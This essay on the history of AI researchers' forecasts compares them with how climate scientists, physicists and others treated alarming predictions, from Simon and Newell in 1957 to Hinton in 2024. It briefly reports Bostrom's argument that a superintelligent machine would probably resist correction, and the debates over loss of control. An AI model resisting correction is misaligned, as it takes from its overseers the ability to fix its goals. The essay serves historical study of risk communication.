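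The most famous early forecasts came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs. Simon delivered them in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the four predictions, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* gives the quoted phrase in full.

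Simon had little evidence for his predictions. He mentioned a program that could tell two printed characters apart, the program he and Newell had written to find proofs in logic, and a few others that played checkers, designed small motors or composed music. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a machine passes for human with at least 30% of interrogators after five minutes | About 2000 | Language models did this in controlled experiments in 2024, about 24 years late |
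| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996, 29 years late if that theorem counts as important |
| Simon and Newell: critics value a computer's music | 1967 | No clear date, because critics disagree |
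| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories are about programs | 1967 | Missed; psychologists widely took up the idea of the mind as a computer only from the late 1970s |
| Wiener's friends, 1959: a computer plays master chess | 1970 to 1985 | The program Belle earned a US master's rating in 1983, on time |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Missed |

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the research institute RAND, objected long before any of these dates had passed. His letter reached *Operations Research*, the journal that had published the address, in March 1958. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, he mockingly offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions". Simon and Newell summed up his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist"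 in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Bellman used "irresponsible" more narrowly, to describe saying that machines "think", "learn" and "create" without explaining what the words meant.

Simon's career did not visibly suffer from his wrong predictions. In 1965 he made an even bolder forecast, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He and Newell shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. When a philosopher of computing wrote to him about the chess prediction in 1998, Simon replied that all four predictions had been "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

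### Dreyfus, Lighthill and the loss of funding

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the failed predictions to argue against the whole field. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Dreyfus argued that AI programs did well on small, well-defined problems and then stalled because, unlike people, they cannot notice what matters in a situation without following rules. He compared the researchers' early successes to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon.

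AI researchers were hostile to Dreyfus. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a rebuttal that he called a "budget of fallacies", and in 1967 researchers enjoyed the news that an MIT chess program had beaten Dreyfus. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, later recalled that he was the only member of the AI community who would be seen eating lunch with Dreyfus. In the 1960s, a critic of bold forecasts could suffer more socially than the people who made them.

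Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact researchers had promised. He blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so quickly with the size of a problem that methods that work on toy examples fail on real ones. He also cited letters from respected scientists who expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000, and treated their expectations as a reason for distrust. The council then cut its support for AI at most British universities.

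In the United States, AI research lost funding for several reasons. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and government agencies largely stopped paying for it. A 1969 law, the Mansfield Amendment, required research funded by the Defense Department to have a direct military purpose, which would have hurt open-ended AI research even if every prediction had come true. A second boom followed in the 1980s, in programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and collapsed towards the end of the decade.

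There is some direct evidence that these experiences made researchers cautious. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, who had lived through the cuts of the 1970s, warned at the field's main American conference in 1984 that inflated expectations would lead to an "AI winter". In 2005 *The New York Times* reported that at the field's low point some computer scientists had avoided the name "artificial intelligence" because they feared people would see them as wild-eyed dreamers.

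Speech recognition gives the best evidence of a change in working methods. In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired the translation committee, accused speech researchers of attracting money through glamour and deceit. When the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, its managers gave every team the same data and had a neutral agency score the results. The linguist Mark Liberman, who took part in this work, has described the arrangement as a defence against Pierce's charge. Shared tests of this kind later spread through most of AI. They rewarded researchers for improving scores on present tasks, but not for making forecasts.

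All of this evidence concerns promises about what AI would be able to do. A researcher who has learned not to promise a talking robot in ten years may also become reluctant to say that robots could be dangerous in fifty, but none of these sources documents that reluctance.

### Who took up the long-range questions

Hans Moravec was the clearest example of an AI researcher who kept making long-range forecasts. He built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, where Simon and Newell also worked. In *Mind Children* (1988), he extrapolated the trend in computer power to predict that supercomputers would match the human brain by 2010 and personal computers would do so by 2030. He expected machines to succeed humanity and mostly welcomed the prospect.

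Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, but readers knew him mainly for his science fiction. At a symposium co-sponsored by NASA in 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay based on that talk, he wrote that Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also suggested that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the idea's effect.

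Ray Kurzweil, a successful inventor and businessman who had built reading machines for blind people, held no academic post in AI. His books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the subject popular and already contained the date of 2029 that he later gave Ford. Kurzweil's forecasts alarmed Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who had high standing in computing, though not in AI. In 2000 Joy argued in *Wired* magazine that scientists should give up some research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because it could end the human race.

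Eliezer Yudkowsky had no degree and taught himself. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, at first to build superhuman AI quickly. He soon came to think that such an AI would be disastrous by default and turned to the problem of making it safe. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had strong academic credentials in a field outside AI. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005.

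Of these six, only Moravec was an established AI researcher. The choice of names exaggerates the pattern, because historians of the subject remember the people who wrote popular books. It omits Shane Legg, for example, who earned a doctorate in AI theory and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and ranked AI as the century's leading risk. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so his forecasts had evidently not kept him from working in AI.

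### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), responded to these outsiders with a panel. Its president at the time, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, convened it in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Under the terms of reference in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, members were to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, nearly all of them prominent AI researchers. They included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, but not Kurzweil, Vinge, Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

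After months of discussion, members of the AAAI panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had debated the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They attributed these ideas to lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers, and did not mention that Turing, Wiener and Good had held them. They also wrote that the biologists in 1975 had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI scientists openly called their progress "somewhat disappointing" compared with earlier hopes.

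The subgroup on long-term concerns proposed to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to share the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". The interim report gave no number or argument for this forecast. Members recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

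At least one member was less comfortable than the summary suggested. David McAllester, who directed a computer science institute in Chicago, discussed the singularity with the theorist Lance Fortnow that summer. According to Fortnow's post *The Singularity* (2009) on the blog Computational Complexity, McAllester would not commit to a date but said the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. The post shows how an institution's collective statement could conceal a dissenting forecast, although McAllester let Fortnow publish his view.

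Horvitz thought computer scientists had to respond to talk of superintelligent machines, according to a news story reposted by Here's the News (2009). But he also drew the kind of boundary that Gieryn described when he told *The New York Times*, "Technologists are replacing religion". A reader of the technology site Slashdot picked out that remark as the highlight of the article (Strudelkugel, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*).

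About five years later, Selman reported in the *Intelligence Explosion* slides that panel members had seen no great urgency, and that warnings "came from outside AI, and were felt to be too alarmist". He also reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds. The main reason he gave was that, after more than fifty years, machines were beginning to see and hear, thanks to neural networks that many researchers had abandoned and whose success the field had not predicted. Selman thought this supported Moravec's old claim that progress depended mainly on computing power.

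His account fits two of the explanations for silence. Researchers distrusted the warnings partly because they came from outsiders, as the norm would suggest. They also became more worried when the technology improved, which suggests that many had sincerely thought the danger was remote.

### *Superintelligence*, the 2015 letter and the 2016 study

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably resist correction, so its designers would have to get its goals right the first time. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book, and it became a bestseller.

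Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, replied in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016 that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. He complained that Bostrom's main evidence about dates came from opinion surveys, one of which Bostrom had run with Vincent Müller. Etzioni then surveyed AAAI fellows himself. Of the 80 who answered, about two-thirds expected superintelligence in more than 25 years and a quarter said never. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell responded in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They said that Bostrom's book had succeeded because of its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni had not addressed. Etzioni had also asked the fellows only about timing, and someone who expects superintelligence in forty years can still be worried about it.

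In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, published an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Hassabis and LeCun signed it, as did Bostrom and Musk. The letter emphasised AI's benefits and described the risks only as "potential pitfalls". An attached list of research priorities began with jobs, law and software verification, and discussed loss of control of superintelligent machines near the end. People who disagreed about the danger could all sign because the letter called only for research and gave no probability or date. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) cites this and similar letters as evidence of a broad consensus that addressing AI risk is important, but readers can infer little from a signature about how likely the signer thought a disaster was.

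The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project meant to report on the field for a century, began in 2014. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to the AAAI panel. The project's first report, in 2016, considered life in a typical North American city in 2030. According to a summary of Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, its panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to do so "in the near future".

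### Reassuring forecasts

Prominent researchers also made reassuring forecasts under their own names. Andrew Ng, who had led Google's deep learning project before becoming chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry that malevolent AI would be developed in the next few hundred years. Fortnow, in his post about McAllester, wrote that people think in ways computers never can and that "we'll never see a Singularity".

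Ng partly refused to forecast. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) cites him as saying that the future is too uncertain for worries about AI risk to be useful. But he also compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, which implies that it is very far away. Brooks's claim covered centuries, so it was a longer-range forecast than Kurzweil's.

Critics of these forecasts mostly argued that they were wrong. Russell replied to Ng that people are already spending huge sums on more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. Fortnow's readers asked what people could do that computers couldn't, and one likened him to the nineteenth-century chemists who thought nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. Nobody in that exchange said that a computer scientist shouldn't predict what would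 never happen.

Critics of alarming forecasts more often attacked the speaker's seriousness. Yampolskiy collected terms such as "pseudoscientific", "crypto-religious", "fearmongers" and "technopanic". The computer scientist Michael Littman objected to speculation itself. In an interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars, and called the context "absurdly speculative".

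This is some evidence of a double standard, but Yampolskiy was arguing for one side and collected insults aimed only at that side. He also did boundary-work himself, calling the most extreme sceptics "deniers" and arguing that most AI researchers were the "wrong experts" because building AI doesn't make someone an expert in its safety. Nobody has drawn a balanced sample of both kinds of forecast and compared the replies.

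Horvitz and Selman of the AAAI panel also grouped Kurzweil's utopia with the loss of control as "radical" views and were sceptical of both, so they did not divide forecasts simply into alarming and reassuring ones. Brooks predicted that little would change soon, and such a forecast sounds modest even when it covers several centuries. Mainstream researchers may have objected most to forecasts of sudden, enormous change, and alarming forecasts are usually of that kind. Brooks also risked his reputation more than most forecasters do. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about robots, AI and spaceflight, and he has graded them in public every January since.

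### Rewards for bold predictions

In *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, argued that incentives pushed people towards bold forecasts. Companies and laboratories raise money by claiming that powerful AI is near, safety organisations do so by claiming that the danger is near, and people who doubt short timelines have less to offer funders. Taylor thought this led to systematic exaggeration that many participants sincerely believed, and she compared it with earlier waves of optimism that had ended in disappointment.

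The history of funding partly supports her. Moravec recalled that American researchers in the 1970s had promised DARPA too much, failed to deliver it, and then felt they had to promise even more in the next proposal. In 1982 Japan's government announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. The United States and Britain did not know whether the plan would work, and it largely failed, but within about a year they had responded with large programmes of their own.

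An incentive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast false, and researchers also had the opposite incentive when they wrote for sceptical colleagues. Both incentives could exist together if different audiences rewarded different things. Investors and government agencies paid for promises of great ability, while journal referees and hiring committees wanted results on present problems. Neither group had much reason to reward a prediction of catastrophe, which could frighten funders and gave referees nothing to check. Yampolskiy reports a small example. After he and a co-author published a paper on deliberately harmful AI, some senior researchers contacted them, worried that it might hurt the field's future funding.

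### What the sequence of events can establish about cause

Some scientists disapproved of forecasting before any AI predictions had failed. Turing was already answering an objection to conjecture in 1950, and Bellman complained about Simon and Newell's predictions in 1958, when the earliest deadline was more than nine years away. This early disapproval came from general ideas about science, so failed predictions cannot be the only reason researchers became reluctant to forecast. But it was mild enough for the founders to ignore without damage to their careers.

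It is harder to tell how much the failures added. If they caused the later caution, researchers in Britain, where Lighthill's report did the most harm, should have become more reluctant to forecast than those in countries where funding continued. Speech and translation researchers, whose funding was cut early, should also have become cautious before other AI researchers. Historians could test this using grant proposals, conference talks and interviews from the 1970s and 1980s, but nobody appears to have done so.

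The written record also contains only what people chose to publish. A researcher who worried about catastrophe in 1985 and said nothing left the same record as one who never thought about it. The panel's records include a few private disagreements, such as McAllester's, because a blogger happened to ask. AI has only one history, in which failed promises, lost funding, slow technical progress and the popularity of science fiction about robots occurred together. Any of them could have made catastrophe seem a subject for outsiders.

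## How other sciences have treated warnings about the future

Researchers in other fields have also had to decide how to treat alarming forecasts, and the best records come from climate science. Climate scientists have published numerical projections since at least 1970, so many of these can now be compared with what happened. Some climate scientists have also complained in print that their colleagues say less in public than they believe.

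### Arrhenius's estimate of 1896

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius was the first to calculate how strongly carbon dioxide warms the Earth. He estimated that doubling the amount in the air would raise temperatures by about 5 °C, according to History of Information's *Arrhenius First Quantifies the Impact of Carbon Dioxide on the Greenhouse Effect*. Climate scientists now usually put the figure at about 3 °C.

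Arrhenius, whom Cotra used as an example of how cautious norms delay a correct conclusion, did not give a warning that others ignored. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air*, he was trying to explain past changes in climate. According to the preface to a modern copy, he did not explicitly say there that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. He did say so in later work, where he welcomed the warming because he expected milder weather in cold countries and better harvests.

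Svante Arrhenius's colleagues objected to the physics behind his 1896 calculation that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the Earth. In 1900 Knut Ångström published measurements suggesting that carbon dioxide already absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. Researchers needed better measurements to show why this was wrong, and continuous records of carbon dioxide in the air began only in 1958. Much of the delay in accepting Arrhenius's result therefore had ordinary scientific causes.

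### Hansen on scientific reticence

James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified when carmakers sued California's air regulator. He said sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked which glaciologists publicly agreed with him and demanded, "Name one!" In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) admitted that he could not name one on the spot, although glaciologists had seemed deeply concerned in conversations and e-mails.

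Hansen blamed scientists' caution on what he called the John Mercer effect, named after a glaciologist who warned in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he thought cautious scientists also got research money more easily. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised the paper at a workshop.

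Richard Kerr, a journalist at *Science*, recorded similar reluctance at a conference in the late 1980s, after Hansen had told Congress that human activity was already warming the planet. Participants told Kerr that most of them would probably agree with Hansen in a secret ballot, but they were bothered that he was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves. This is good evidence of a gap between private and public views, though it comes from a few people at one meeting. Hansen conceded that he could not prove reticence existed.

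His main example was the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm this century. The figures left out any future increase in how fast the ice sheets flow into the sea. Richard Alley, a lead author, said that many people had wanted the panel to extrapolate, but "we dug our heels in" because they did not know enough to give an answer.

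Hansen extrapolated by supposing that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that the amount would double every decade. Over nine decades, they would add a total of 511 cm, or about 5 metres. He could not prove that ten years was the right doubling time, but readers will soon be able to check it. On his schedule, the ice sheets alone would add 4 cm between 2025 and 2035, about as much per decade as all causes together have been adding since 2018.

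### The "least drama" study

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, looked for the effect of reticence in climate scientists' projections. Scientists who merely feared being wrong should overestimate about as often as they underestimate, but those who particularly feared looking alarmist should underestimate more often. Brysse and her colleagues called this tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama".

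They relied on other researchers' reviews comparing IPCC projections with observations. Between 2008 and 2011 they also interviewed scientists who studied the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

| Projection | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 1990: warming and sea-level rise | Both were smaller than projected | Too high |
| IPCC, 2001: warming | 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the projected range | Little or none |
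| IPCC, 2001: sea level rises by less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Models in the IPCC's 2007 report: retreat of Arctic summer sea ice | By 2007 the ice had retreated faster than in any of the models | Too low |

Brysse and colleagues concluded that the recent assessments had been about right or had underestimated change. They acknowledged that the reviews covered a small share of all climate projections and that each error could have several causes. Brysse and colleagues also counted a 2009 report, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, as independent support for a 2007 comparison by Stefan Rahmstorf and others, although Rahmstorf was an author of both.

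The interviews are closer to direct evidence of self-censorship. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than what they put in the IPCC's report. The ozone chemist Neil Harris thought authors had become more careful after industry vilified Ben Santer, who had led the 1995 chapter attributing global warming to human activity. But several scientists who wrote the 2007 report defended their treatment of the ice sheets as the best judgement possible at the time.

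Those authors could instead have used the existing ice-sheet models with a warning, given several rough estimates, or described their range as a probable minimum. Brysse and her co-authors wrote that refusing to give an estimate might count as "the ultimate version of under-prediction". Some scientists complained that the published range made the expected rise look smaller than it was likely to be. Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* suggests another motive. Scientists may fear that readers will dismiss a report's findings as opinions if it contains disagreement, so they look for a statement everyone can accept.

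Scientists had also recently seen colleagues attacked for raising a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA researchers warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, after measuring high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical. The late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole appeared. *The Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at another government agency implied that this was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. Brysse and her co-authors knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

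They attributed the bias mainly to scientists' own ideal of being unemotional and restrained, which political attacks reinforced. As evidence, they cited geologists who resisted the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too spectacular, even though no industry had a stake in the argument. But the asteroid theory was about the distant past, so the example suggests a general distrust of dramatic claims rather than a specific objection to forecasting.

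### What critics and later records add

In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, who succeeded Hansen at the Goddard Institute, called this evidence "weak tea". He thought the examples showed that scientists prefer calculations to qualitative reasoning, not that they avoid drama. Some of his colleagues had confidently predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and in 2008 others had predicted imminent global cooling. He criticised both predictions for having too little physical basis, and said he had helped make a dramatic and successful prediction about Arctic ozone. He also complained that the idea of reticence lets people dismiss any scientist who disputes an exciting doomsday scenario.

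A climate scientist who signed as "stefan" replied below the post that people who make dramatic predictions are exceptions, and that it is safer to stay in the moderate mainstream because such predictions risk ridicule from colleagues, public attacks and a loss of credibility.

Later comparisons found evidence of a bias towards caution in some projections but not in others. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) found that models published between 1970 and 2007 were skilful at projecting warming. Their errors did not lean towards caution. Of 17 projections, ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too high and three were too low, according to Skeptical Science.

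Sea level was harder to project. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the IPCC's most likely projection in 1996 was a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and that the actual rise was 9 cm. But the panel did worst on melting ice sheets, where its models were weakest. It underestimated their contribution by more than 2 cm, so other errors must have partly offset this one.

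*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 74 studies and found that most upper estimates for high emissions exceeded the IPCC's. Part of the gap arises because the panel's 2013 range had at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, while other studies often gave a 90% range, which is wider. Garner and colleagues also thought that a large group seeking consensus may tend towards cautious results. The panel's decision to publish only the narrower range could be an example of this caution.

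A newer study suggests the opposite. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC technical summaries, the shorter summaries for policymakers, and newspapers. The policymakers' summaries emphasised the severe end of the technical ranges, and newspapers emphasised it even more. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of the IPCC, wrote in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the study "comprehensively refutes" the claim that climate scientists underplay their findings.

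The study compares texts with other texts, not with the climate, so it cannot show whether the assessments overstate or understate climate change. A summary can emphasise the top of a range that is itself too low. According to Pielke, the shift towards severity was largest in the 2007 assessment, which also left out faster ice flow. Government representatives also help to write the summaries for policymakers, so the wording does not reflect scientists' choices alone.

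Climate scientists do talk about catastrophe. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, found that extreme emissions scenarios, which they consider implausible, made up about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on impacts. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting scenarios is a poor measure of whether anyone has studied catastrophe, and that researchers study high levels of warming too little given how likely they are. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes a statement, signed by more than 11,000 scientists, that scientists have "a moral obligation to clearly warn humanity of any catastrophic threat".

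### Rutherford and Szilard

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". No nuclear physicist had higher standing. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany and had no post, read about the speech in *The Times*. He soon thought of a chain reaction, in which an atom absorbs one neutron and emits two, which then strike other atoms. He applied for patents in 1934 and assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

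Szilard kept quiet because he feared that Germany would build a bomb, not because he thought forecasting was unscientific. After chemists in Berlin split uranium in late 1938, he urged physicists to withhold their results, but a team in Paris published anyway. As Szilard remembered it, Enrico Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility and put it at 10%. Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard later said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing the possibility down and to Szilard meant taking precautions. In December 1942 Fermi and Szilard's group produced a chain reaction in Chicago.

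The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford, despite his public dismissal, was more concerned in private and had advised a senior civil servant, Maurice Hankey, to keep an eye on the subject.

### Sagan and nuclear winter

Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell, was perhaps the best-known scientist in America after his television series *Cosmos*. In 1983 he and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and keep the interiors of continents below freezing for months. Sagan announced the result in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, nearly two months before their paper appeared in *Science*.

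Critics objected to both the publicity and the model, which treated the atmosphere as a single column of air with no winds or oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, though they still expected serious harm. Schneider later wrote about the "double ethical bind" of a scientist who owes the public every caveat but needs simple, frightening statements to get its attention. Brysse and colleagues point out that his opponents often quoted only the part about frightening statements.

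In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so, and he later admitted the mistake. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences voted not to admit him. Many people blamed prejudice against popularisers, and his warnings about nuclear winter may have contributed, but members did not have to give reasons for their votes.

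Researchers returned to nuclear winter with better models in 2007 and again found long, severe cooling. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and only a nuclear war could test the whole forecast. Even so, Kemp and colleagues credit nuclear winter modelling with strengthening disarmament efforts.

### Drexler and Smalley

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that runaway copies could destroy the living world. Drexler had no standing as a chemist. He received his doctorate from MIT in 1991, under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

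Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry, replied in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to position single atoms and too sticky to release them. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers and that ribosomes in living cells already build proteins from smaller molecules. In their exchange published in December 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and his followers of scaring children and promised that "there will be no such monster" as the self-replicating nanobot.

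Smalley's chemical arguments were legitimate, but his promise was itself a long-range forecast. He also had an interest in calming the public, because the US government was spending heavily on nanotechnology and he was one of the field's leading advocates. Most of the money went to materials and chemistry, and little went to Drexler's programme. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what machines like Drexler's would eventually be able to do. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, but that is only weak evidence that Smalley was right, because few researchers have tried.

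### The L'Aquila trial

An Italian case partly contradicts the impression these disputes give that alarm is riskier for a scientist than reassurance. In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened people in L'Aquila. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas, warned of a large earthquake, and the authorities reported him to the police for spreading alarm. On 31 March the government's commission on major risks met in the town. Bernardo De Bernardinis, an official at the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they released energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

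In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Relatives had testified that some victims stayed indoors because of the reassurance, although local people traditionally slept outside after tremors. The prosecution argued that the defendants had assessed the danger poorly and misinformed the public, though newspapers often described the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

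Scientists can therefore face punishment for reassuring the public, but in this case it did not come from their colleagues. More than 5,000 researchers had signed a letter supporting the defendants. The police acted against Giuliani before the earthquake, whereas prosecutors acted against the commission only after hundreds of people had died. False reassurance embarrasses the person who gave it only if the disaster comes, while a false alarm does so as soon as the predicted date passes.

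### How far the cases apply to AI

Climate scientists agree on the basic physics of warming, and they can test their models against temperature records and past climates. Their temperature projections were respectable science even when the results were alarming. AI researchers have no agreed model that leads from present systems to human extinction, so the IPCC's treatment of the ice sheets in 2007 is a closer comparison. If AI researchers followed that example, they would publish estimates for what they could calculate and omit the rapid changes that worried them most. This is a conjecture based on a single IPCC decision.

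Forecasts of nuclear winter and assemblers are closer to forecasts of AI catastrophe, since they also concerned something that had never happened. But Sagan's critics could build a better model of the atmosphere, and Smalley could appeal to well-tested chemistry. People who dismiss AI catastrophe have no comparable theory of what future machines will do. The outside pressures also differ, since fossil fuel companies attacked scientists who warned about their product, while several heads of AI companies have themselves warned about AI.

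Writers also choose famous cases because of how they ended. People remember Rutherford's "moonshine" remark because the atomic bomb followed, and have forgotten most of the eminent scientists whose dismissals were correct. Suppose experts dismiss 100 alarming ideas and three of them come true. Someone who collects only the famous mistakes will find the experts wrong in all three cases, although they were right about the other 97.

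Someone who wanted to discredit warnings could cite failed ones instead. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Burgess and colleagues argue that such overpopulation forecasts contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. The reviews of IPCC projections are better evidence than any of these stories, because the panel published its projections before anyone knew which would turn out to be wrong.

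## What researchers have said in public since 2023 and what held them back

In May 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google, where he had worked part-time for ten years, and began to warn about AI in public. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* quotes him as saying in an interview that he could not speak freely "as long as I'm paid by Google".

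Hinton did not accuse Google of silencing him. He wrote in the tweet, which WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* also quotes, that the company had "acted very responsibly". He was 75 and gave his age as another reason for leaving. But he spoke more bluntly afterwards. In March 2023, while he still worked for Google, a CBS interviewer asked him about AI wiping out humanity, and he said only that it was "not inconceivable". In December 2024 he told the BBC that the chance of human extinction within thirty years was 10% to 20%.

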